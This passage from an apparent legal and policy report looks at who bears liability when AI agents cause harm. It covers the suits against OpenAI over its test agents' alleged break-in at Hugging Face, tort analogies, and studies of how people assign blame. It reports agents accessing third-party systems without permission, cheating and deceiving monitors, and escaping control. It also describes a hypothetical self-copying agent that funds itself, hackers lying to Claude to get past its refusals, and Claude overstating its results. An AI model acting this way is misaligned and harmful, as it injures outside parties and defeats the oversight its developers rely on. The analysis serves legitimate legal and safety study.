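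To use that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. A 2023 decision, *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, gives some support for counting that time as a loss, because the state's supreme court let an organisation sue after it had spent staff time responding to a practice it thought unlawful. OpenAI could reply that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work.

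Knowledge will probably be harder to prove. The complaint, as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

The agents' reasoning may show that they recognised the access was unauthorised, but a court would have to decide whether software can have knowledge in the legal sense and, if so, whether that knowledge counts as the company's. According to OpenAI, its employees connected the attack to their own tests only after it was over, so actual knowledge of it looks unlikely. Willful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was very probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST can point out that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering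 that agents had taken over the shared service. OpenAI can answer that its staff were careless at worst, because they believed they had closed the security holes.

Another difficulty is that employees knew different things. One team knew about the agents' message board well before the leaders of the July response did. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew, but other courts have been wary of doing so when a company's state of mind is at issue.

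OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons." Hugging Face has the clearest injury, but it is not in the case to prove it.

### California's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in the same court on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition and is a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments."

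Part of the case is about deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strong safeguards while testing models that it knew would cheat, deceive monitors and attack third parties (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that they caused the attack.

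Causation matters more for public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the community shares. California courts have accepted such claims against companies that promoted a known hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside houses when they knew it was dangerous. In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), another appeals panel rejected claims against gun makers because the plaintiffs had not connected the makers' sales practices to the guns that criminals used. Bonta has a shorter causal link to prove than the gun plaintiffs did, because OpenAI ran the tests itself. He may have more trouble showing that an attack on one company, together with the risk of other attacks, interferes with a public right.

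Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). He also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These allegations are consistent under the Restatement's rule, because OpenAI could foresee that its agents might attack somebody even if it could not predict how. Bonta makes the same point with evidence that OpenAI had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years.

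Bonta has taken the mere tool view of blame, in which the attack is something the company did with its models, but his case still depends on the models being dangerous.

OpenAI's main reply is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. It adds that it has published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. What other labs do is evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive forecasts. Few tugboats carried radios then, but he reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

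The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants (the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC), the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each misleading marketing communication as a violation.

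Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Bonta's was then less than three weeks old.

### The defence that California has ruled out

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm."

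Legislators were acting early, since the California Senate Office of Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), found one case in which a company had tried the defence and none in which it had succeeded. In that case, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

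The section does not make a company liable for everything its AI does. A plaintiff in a negligence case still has to prove all the usual elements, and the defendant keeps several answers:

- **Causation.** OpenAI could argue that a particular failing made no difference, for example that stopping the June 27 run would not have prevented the July attack.
- **Foreseeability.** A developer could argue that no reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm.
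- **Other people's fault.** OpenAI could point to JFrog's flawed software, the users who exposed their credentials or Hugging Face's own security.

Legislators added the list of permitted defences after the state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected that judges might otherwise exclude any evidence about how an AI behaved. A defendant may not argue that it isn't responsible because the AI acted by itself, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. The two arguments will often rest on the same evidence. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned that learning systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee. A developer whose AI behaves very unexpectedly may therefore lose little from the new law.

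The wording also refers to harm "to the plaintiff," which fits a suit by Hugging Face better than one by LASST, whose own injury is lost staff time. OpenAI may therefore argue that the section does not apply.

California has now written part of Hart and Honoré's principle into law, since a defendant there cannot argue that an AI was the free agent whose choice broke the causal chain.

### Why a prosecution would be harder

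LASST is using a criminal statute in a civil case, so it needs to show only that its version of events is more likely true than not. A prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, including what people at OpenAI knew or intended.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. One part covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the AI companies intended the break-ins. He thinks an agent's own intentions would be hard to attribute to its developer (Eric Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

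FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act." That standard would exclude OpenAI, based on what is known so far. But Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to consider making an example of such a company if its agent did serious damage. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the law could develop in several directions.

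British law may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks Britain's 1990 hacking statute fits less well if the fault lies in careless design or containment. It asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real cyber harm should be a crime. Prosecutors of such an offence would focus on the decision to run the test rather than on the break-in, and there is much more evidence of what people knew when they made that decision.

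### Employee, tiger, product or dynamite

Judges often deal with a new technology by comparing it to something familiar. The comparison they choose for AI agents will determine which human act counts as the legal cause.

Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule does not make a company liable for what its AI agent does, because the agent would have to commit a wrong first, and an AI cannot commit a wrong in law. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes making deployers liable as if they had done whatever the AI did. Where intent matters, a court would look for it in the AI. OpenAI would then be treated as having hacked Hugging Face itself. The proposal's weak point is the evidence of intent, since Anthropic has found that what a model writes about its beliefs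 can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, hesitantly compared the models to a tiger. He told the Associated Press that an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible even without meaning the tiger to hurt anyone. This comparison treats the failure to lock the cage as the cause. Tort law is stricter, because the owner of a wild animal usually pays for the injuries it inflicts even if the cage was securely locked, so the cause that counts is the decision to keep the animal. Owners of dogs traditionally pay without proof of carelessness only if they knew that the dog was dangerous. Under the dog rule, a developer might have escaped liability for the first AI break-in, but after the summer of 2026 it could hardly claim not to know that hacking agents were dangerous.

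In product liability, the cause is a defect. The plaintiff typically has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, often by describing a safer one, or that the maker failed to warn of the danger. A European directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make such claims easier for people harmed by defective commercial software. The analogy to a faulty product that a customer bought fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because the research model that did most of the damage was never on sale. Ramakrishnan would still borrow one useful idea from product law. If a model did something close to a crime, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

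The strictest comparison is with explosives, whose users must pay for the damage even if they took every care, because blasting is an abnormally dangerous activity. Porcaro argues for extending this rule to advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. The cause would then be the decision to carry on the activity at all, which suits systems that nobody can reliably contain. But under the Restatement, the activity must remain highly dangerous even when everyone is careful, and must not be in common use. OpenAI's test might fail the first condition, since a properly isolated sandbox would probably have contained those agents. Ordinary AI agents would fail the second. Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

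Congress could settle the matter without an analogy. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems.

### Splitting the bill

When several defendants are liable, a court has to divide the loss. Suppose the blackout in the invented case injured a woman who depends on a ventilator at home. A jury puts her loss at $10 million, with $6 million for medical care and lost earnings and $4 million for pain and suffering. It assigns 50 percent of the fault to the utility, 30 percent to the software supplier and 10 percent to the AI's developer. It assigns the remaining 10 percent to the woman because she ignored the utility's offer of a free backup battery.

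Under comparative fault, the woman bears her own share, so she can recover at most $9 million. The supplier then goes bankrupt and pays nothing. How much she receives depends on state law.

| Rule | How it works | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Each defendant pays only its own share | $5 million from the utility and $1 million from the developer: $6 million |
| Joint and several liability | She may collect everything from any defendant that can pay | $9 million |
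| California's rule | Joint for financial losses, several for pain and suffering | $5.4 million plus $2.4 million: $7.8 million |

Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $9 million from the developer, which was only 10 percent at fault. The developer would then have to recover what it could from the utility. This seems harsh, but somebody has to bear the supplier's unpaid $3 million, and under several liability the injured woman does. Joint liability also gives a rich developer a reason to care whether the companies that use its models are competent and insured.

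Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, fault shares have to add up to 100 percent, so a defendant gains whenever the jury blames someone else. Suppose the jury could also blame the AI and gave it 40 percent of the fault, cutting everyone else's share in proportion. Under several liability, the utility would owe $3 million and the developer $600,000, and the woman would collect $3.6 million instead of $6 million because a model has no money. Section 1714.46 should prevent this in California. It allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity," and a court is unlikely to treat a model as either.

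### Catastrophes beyond the reach of a court

Tort law deters carelessness by making companies expect to pay for it, which works only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and a $200 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $10 billion. The developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $100 million, and it has a financial reason to refuse. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion either.

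The worst catastrophes might also leave no court, no records and no surviving plaintiff. Nobody could sue over human extinction, so the prospect of such a lawsuit cannot deter anyone.

An AI with no owner makes liability hard to apply at a much smaller scale. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that has copied itself to a rented server and pays for it with funds only the agent controls. Lopez knows of no documented case but thinks existing technology would allow one. California could sue OpenAI because the company owned the agents, but Lucy's victims might never learn where the agent came from.

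*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software, citing maritime law as a precedent. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it did, even when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The law treats the ship as a defendant for convenience, without supposing that it is conscious.

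The comparison is imperfect because a ship is in a single harbour, while an agent may have copies on several continents. But even an ownerless agent has human enablers. Someone wrote it, someone released the model it runs on, and a hosting company sells it computing power every month. The physical dependence version of the "cannot act alone" objection correctly implies that these people could stop it, provided they know what they are hosting. Section 1714.46 may not cover the hosting company, because it is unclear whether the company "developed, modified, or used" the agent.

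### Charging for near misses

To address losses too large for anyone to pay, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation, even if the company acted without malice. In his example, an AI running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug. The participants' injuries are modest, but the same tendencies in a more capable system could have led to a disaster.

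Suppose that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident for the same underlying reason. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the company feel that cost in advance, a court would divide it by the probability of the accident:

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

If the accident happened, the company would owe $1 billion in punitive damages as well as the $50 million. That would give the company a reason, before releasing the model, to spend up to $10 million more on preventing whatever could cause both.

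The formula depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $100 billion, but expert witnesses could easily disagree about that chance by more than a factor of a hundred. Weil's supporters can answer that the present method sets the charge at zero, which must be wrong if there is any risk.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice, recklessness or something similar. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are twenty times as large. There is some precedent for considering harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court upheld a much higher ratio, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. Legislation would be a safer basis for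 such damages than hoping judges extend that case.

The proposal also depends on smaller accidents that happen before the catastrophe and share its cause. If an AI behaved well until it could do enormous harm, there might be no earlier accident to award damages for. Someone also has to sue. The attack on Hugging Face is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind, but the company with the best claim had not sued, and its losses may be small.

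Large penalties for near misses would also give companies a stronger reason to hide them. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI kept more than 50 loss-of-control incidents from the public even though it faced no such penalty. Weil's scheme would therefore need compulsory reporting, with penalties for concealment large enough that reporting a near miss costs less than hiding it.

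## Experiments on how people divide blame between AI, user and developer

In an American trial over something like the invented blackout, a jury would usually decide how much fault each party bears. The judge instructs jurors, but nobody trains them in causation. Hart and Honoré saw no great problem with this, because they held that causation in law rests on the same common sense people use outside court. Even if Stapleton is right that appeals to common sense are empty, jurors will still rely on theirs, and so will the voters and legislators who decide which companies to regulate. Several groups of researchers have tested how people apply that common sense when an AI takes part in a harm.

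### One bank theft in several versions

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American adults about an invented crime. Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly." The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution, which is close to the but-for test. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

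Fifty people took part in the first study. On average they rated the AI at 80 as a cause and Brown at 42, and the blame ratings were similar. About 160 people took part in each of four further studies, which changed who decided what, or who was involved. These are the average ratings for causing the losses in the versions where the AI did the hacking:

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
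|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | not in story |
| User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | not in story |
| User tells the AI to hack; developer knew of the danger | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| AI chooses hacking; developer skipped safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| User tells the AI to hack; AI has two parts | 89 | 52 (language model), 57 (tool) | not in story |
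| AI chooses hacking; AI has two parts | 25 | 69 (language model), 78 (tool) | not in story |

The biggest difference in the first three rows comes from whether Brown specified the means. When he did, participants saw him and the AI as but-for causes about equally, rating the losses similarly unlikely without either one (24 out of 100 without Brown and 22 without the AI). They still rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause, which Mill would have said they had no right to do. Carro and Lagnado think this is because participants saw the AI as having little freedom to do anything else. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a similar pattern for a legal decision. As the AI's role grew, participants' ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

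The version in which Brown ordered the hacking also introduced him as "a malicious user," so some of the rise in his rating from 51 to 82 could be a reaction to his bad motive.

In the third version, Brown only tells the AI about his political plans and his need for funds. The AI starts seeking power for itself and steals the money to increase its influence. The ratings barely changed. Participants distinguished sharply between misuse and misalignment, but they did not see a power-seeking AI as more of a cause than one that committed a crime to reach an innocent goal. They still gave Brown a rating of 48, although he had not asked the AI to do anything.

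### Swapping the human and the AI

In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, participants rated his causal role at 84 and the AI's at 56. When the AI only told him to make money quickly and hacking was his own idea, they rated his role at 93 and the AI's at 27.

Participants rated the human, Brown, higher than the AI for the same act. They gave Brown 93 for choosing to hack and the AI 80. They were also harsher on the human for the same request, giving Brown 51 for asking an AI to make money.

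The AI's low rating of 27 fits Hart and Honoré's principle, because Brown's free choice to commit a crime comes between the AI's request and the theft. But the swap changed both parties at once, so the AI might have got a low rating because a human made the later choice, or simply because it was an AI. A version with two humans would have helped separate these explanations.

### Adding a developer

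The fourth study added the company that made the AI to the scenario. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company had not tested the AI properly, and Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

Participants rated the developer about equally as a cause in both versions (78 and 82), so not testing did not noticeably lower its rating. They thought the company could foresee the harm better when it had seen the test results (81 against 62). The comparison is imperfect because Brown was a criminal in one version and careless in the other.

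Adding a developer to the scenario mostly lowered the rating of the user, Brown, as a cause. When the AI chose the hacking, his rating was 38, compared with 51 in the version without a developer, even though he had also neglected to watch the AI in the version with one. The AI's rating did not change by a statistically significant amount.

When Brown ordered the hacking, participants in this study rated how likely the losses would have been without him at 59 out of 100, compared with 24 in the version without a developer. Perhaps they assumed that somebody else would have misused such a dangerous product. They still rated him the strongest cause, at 86. If jurors think the same way, "someone else would have done it" would be a weak defence in court, as it is in philosophy.

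Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. The results do show that people readily find somebody to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found the same in the United States, Japan and Germany, where people blamed a human-robot team about as much as a team of two humans. But Matthias worried that nobody might deserve the blame, and no survey can settle that. The developer in both of Carro and Lagnado's stories had also done something plainly wrong. A story in which the developer had tested carefully and found no problems would have been a harder test.

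### How the description of an AI changes the ratings

In the last study, participants read that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model. They rated Brown at 25, half his rating when the AI was a single system, although his request was the same.

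On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the extra detail should make no difference to Brown's responsibility, because the theft still depended on his request. The drop suggests that a defence lawyer might help a careless user by describing the machinery at length. However, some of the drop may come from differences between the participants, who were about eight years older on average in this study than in the second and were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

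The evidence that wording matters is weaker. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.," whose bad medical advice killed one patient and put others in hospital. Half read that Dr. A.I. "made an error," and half read a version that described it as the company's instrument. The average ratings hardly differed between the versions, at 50 and 49 out of 100 for the AI and 72 and 69 for the company. But in a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent. This gives limited support to Wasserziehr's warning about humanising AI.

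The students also disagreed widely, which the average does not show. Sixteen gave the AI 0 and eleven gave it 100. A jury drawn from such a group could include both people who think the AI is fully responsible and people who think it cannot be responsible at all.

### Mock jurors who can no longer blame the AI

In most of these experiments, blaming the AI has no consequences for anyone. In court, shares of fault must add up to 100 percent, and an AI cannot be assigned a share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where jurors put the blame they would otherwise have given the AI.

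They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and taught them a simplified legal definition of fault. Each juror then judged two of four stories, in all of which somebody lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones a woman's voice and posts the recordings, and a scammer uses one to extract a ransom from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
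- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records from the server they share.

In the first phase, jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Jurors blamed the AI much more often in the manuscript and data stories, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first." Another gave it 35 percent but thought the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

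Most jurors gave the AI no fault at all, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants gave it high ratings. The methods probably explain much of this difference. A juror who gives the AI 30 percent has to take it from somebody else, and fault is legally defined as a failure to take reasonable care, a standard many people may find odd to apply to software. The AI in the bank story also committed a serious crime.

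Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between perceiving a mind and blaming the AI, but they asked about AI systems the jurors use every day, which may seem quite different from one that deletes a stranger's files.

### Where the AI's share goes

In the second phase, jurors learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three. Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when some of the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Leakage occurred in either 27 or 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. Three jurors who began with the same verdict on the leaked manuscript show why:

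| Fault, in percent | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, second phase | 10 | 55 | 35 | excluded |
| Second juror, second phase | 12 | 47 | 41 | excluded |
| Third juror, second phase | 25 | 30 | 45 | excluded |

The first juror gave the AI's whole 15 percent to the deployer, so there was no leakage. The second scaled up the other parties' shares in proportion, which counts as leakage if the deployer should have absorbed the whole 15 percent, but not if proportional scaling is the fair baseline. The third juror's verdict counts as leakage either way, because the victim and the user got more than their proportional shares and the deployer ended up with less fault than it started with.

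Under the stricter standard, by which the deployer should absorb everything, blame leaked in 71 of 97 verdicts (73 percent). Under the proportional standard, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The second total leaves out two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault, because they had no other shares to scale up. Both percentages are shares of verdicts and do not measure how much fault moved.

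The stricter standard makes sense for anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for its employees. The proportional standard resembles what American courts usually do with the share of a defendant who is bankrupt or immune. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors did something unexpected, because a juror who ignores the AI and keeps everyone else's relative fault the same will show leakage under the stricter standard.

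If damages are reduced by the victim's share of the fault, the author would recover up to $90,000 under the first juror's verdict and up to $75,000 under the third's. This suggests that even if a law like California's section 1714.46 stops defendants from blaming the AI, jurors may still move some of that blame to the victim.

### Telling jurors what their verdict will cost

In the third phase, jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. For about two-thirds of them, the rules included a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim who bears half the fault or more gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues expected some jurors to adjust their findings to help the victim.

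In the groups told about a threshold, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that wasn't told. Nine of those 10 crossings favoured the victim. Across the four threshold rules combined, jurors were about 4 percentage points more likely to end up on the victim's side of the threshold, but no single rule had a clear effect.

Some jurors appear to have deliberately moved a party's share of fault across a legal threshold. One lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, which raised the victim's compensation from nothing to $51,000, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised a deployer's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51 percent, the level that would make the deployer liable for the user's share too. Jurors who explained such a change did not mention the legal rule.

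Real jurors might change their percentages more than these mock jurors did. The mock jurors had already given a set of percentages and could see them on the screen, so a large change would have looked inconsistent. They also judged alone, had at least a bachelor's degree, and had passed a test on the legal definition of fault. Many people gave up before finishing.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Their results suggest that few jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. But the rule would protect a victim only when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay. It would not have helped in 23 of the 97 verdicts, where jurors shifted blame only to the victim.

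### Do people blame machines more than humans?

Earlier experiments on self-driving cars seem to conflict. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) found that people blame a machine less than a human when both make a mistake. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blame machines more for the same mistake.

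Who was driving explains much of the conflict. Awad and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. Their ratings, out of 100, combine blame and causal responsibility, which participants judged almost identically. When a machine was driving with a human as backup, as in the Uber crash, and both failed to avoid a pedestrian, the machine's average rating was 57 and the human's was 73. When only the backup driver made a mistake, machines and humans got nearly the same rating, at 84 and 87.

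In a second study, a machine driving alone got a blame score of 76, and a machine that shared the car with a human got 49 or 60, depending on its role. The human got 76 alone and 70 to 73 with a machine. This only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone, because sharing the car lowered the machine's blame without raising the human's.

In two studies, Franklin and colleagues asked 515 people about cars with one driver, either a human or a machine, so nobody else in the car could share the blame. Separate groups read about the human and the machine making the same mistakes. Participants blamed the machines somewhat more overall, although they had expected machines to make more mistakes. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard.

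This leaves a smaller conflict, because Awad and colleagues also included cars with one driver and found no such difference. Their stories involved a simple choice between swerving and staying in lane, and in Franklin and colleagues' second study the difference was inconclusive for simple situations. The questions also differed, with Awad and colleagues having participants rate the car or its maker alongside the person inside, while Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver. *The Double Standard of Ownership* suggests that people looking for somebody to blame may settle on the only candidate available. That could inflate a machine's rating if participants would otherwise have blamed its manufacturer.

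The bank story fits both sets of results. The AI got more blame than Brown when he had only asked for money, because he had done little wrong. When the human and the AI did the same thing, the human got more blame. A review of 162 studies by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, also found that people attribute less responsibility to artificial agents than to humans who perform equally well. But participants in those studies interacted with the agent, or imagined interacting with it, so they may judge differently from jurors.

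### Larger harms and missing parties

The worst outcomes in the stories about cars, banks and bad advice are a few deaths or the loss of millions of dollars, so none of the experiments shows how people would divide blame after a disaster that killed thousands. The stories are also only a paragraph or two long, and they present as fact things that investigators would have to discover. Participants read that the AI had chosen to hack the bank "autonomously," but people were still arguing about what such a word means months after the attack on Hugging Face.

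The lists of candidates for blame leave out most of the infrastructure and all of the institutions. The AI got into the bank through security flaws, but participants could not rate the bank or the regulator that should have inspected it. Brown's ratings were lower when the list included a developer or split the AI in two, so a longer list might have changed the results again.

The ratings also don't show where a harm is best prevented. Participants rated Brown the strongest cause when he ordered the hacking, but a safeguard added by the developer could also have stopped the AI's millions of other users from making the same request.

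Awad and colleagues worry that if people blame a machine less whenever a human also made a mistake, juries may put too little pressure on its manufacturer to make it safer. They compare this to the American car industry before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on bad driving and manufacturers rarely had to pay for occupants' injuries. Manufacturers began to design cars that protected occupants in a crash only after the law required it.

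## Attacks that people plan and AI helps carry out

Henry Brown, the user who told an AI to hack a bank in an experiment, was fictional, but a real group had already used an AI in much the same way. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. This was misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because people chose the aim and the AI helped them pursue it.

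### Who did what in the espionage campaign

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, and that human operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from studying a system to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

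These figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to causation. If an intrusion could not go ahead until an operator approved it, the approval was a but-for cause. Claude's work was also a but-for cause, unless the group would have used something else instead. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, ten minutes of reviewing and four hours of hacking can both have a degree of responsibility of 1, the maximum.

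The estimate also appears to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software framework that ran the campaign, and that this was the hardest part. The operators also had to lie to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse requests to help with hacking.

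Many security specialists thought the company had exaggerated the AI's role. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the attack used standard methods that defenders can already detect, and that the report contained nothing they could act on. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical details privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but complained that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had actually sped up or how often people had to step in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning rules that favour established companies (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

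Anthropic's own findings support some of these doubts. Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. But this was how models performed in 2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ten months later ran for days without any operator checking their work.

Klein thinks the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. That is mostly a saving for a state that can hire ten hackers, but it matters more for a group that cannot. Elkus argued that plans fail because people are hard to control. An AI that replaces nine of the ten people removes much of that difficulty for the human planner. The "cannot act alone" objection is true of this campaign, but it does not lower the risk, because the people Claude needed were the ones who wanted the attack. Any resistance had to come from Claude,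 Anthropic or the targets' own defences.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the attack to June, when a Binance engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance caught this and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and the rest of the team. In September they compromised another engineer's device through a fake job interview, and from there eventually reached the systems that authorise payments.

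Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among five techniques the attackers used. The tool belonged to Binance, as The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) also reports, so the exchange was both a deployer and the victim.

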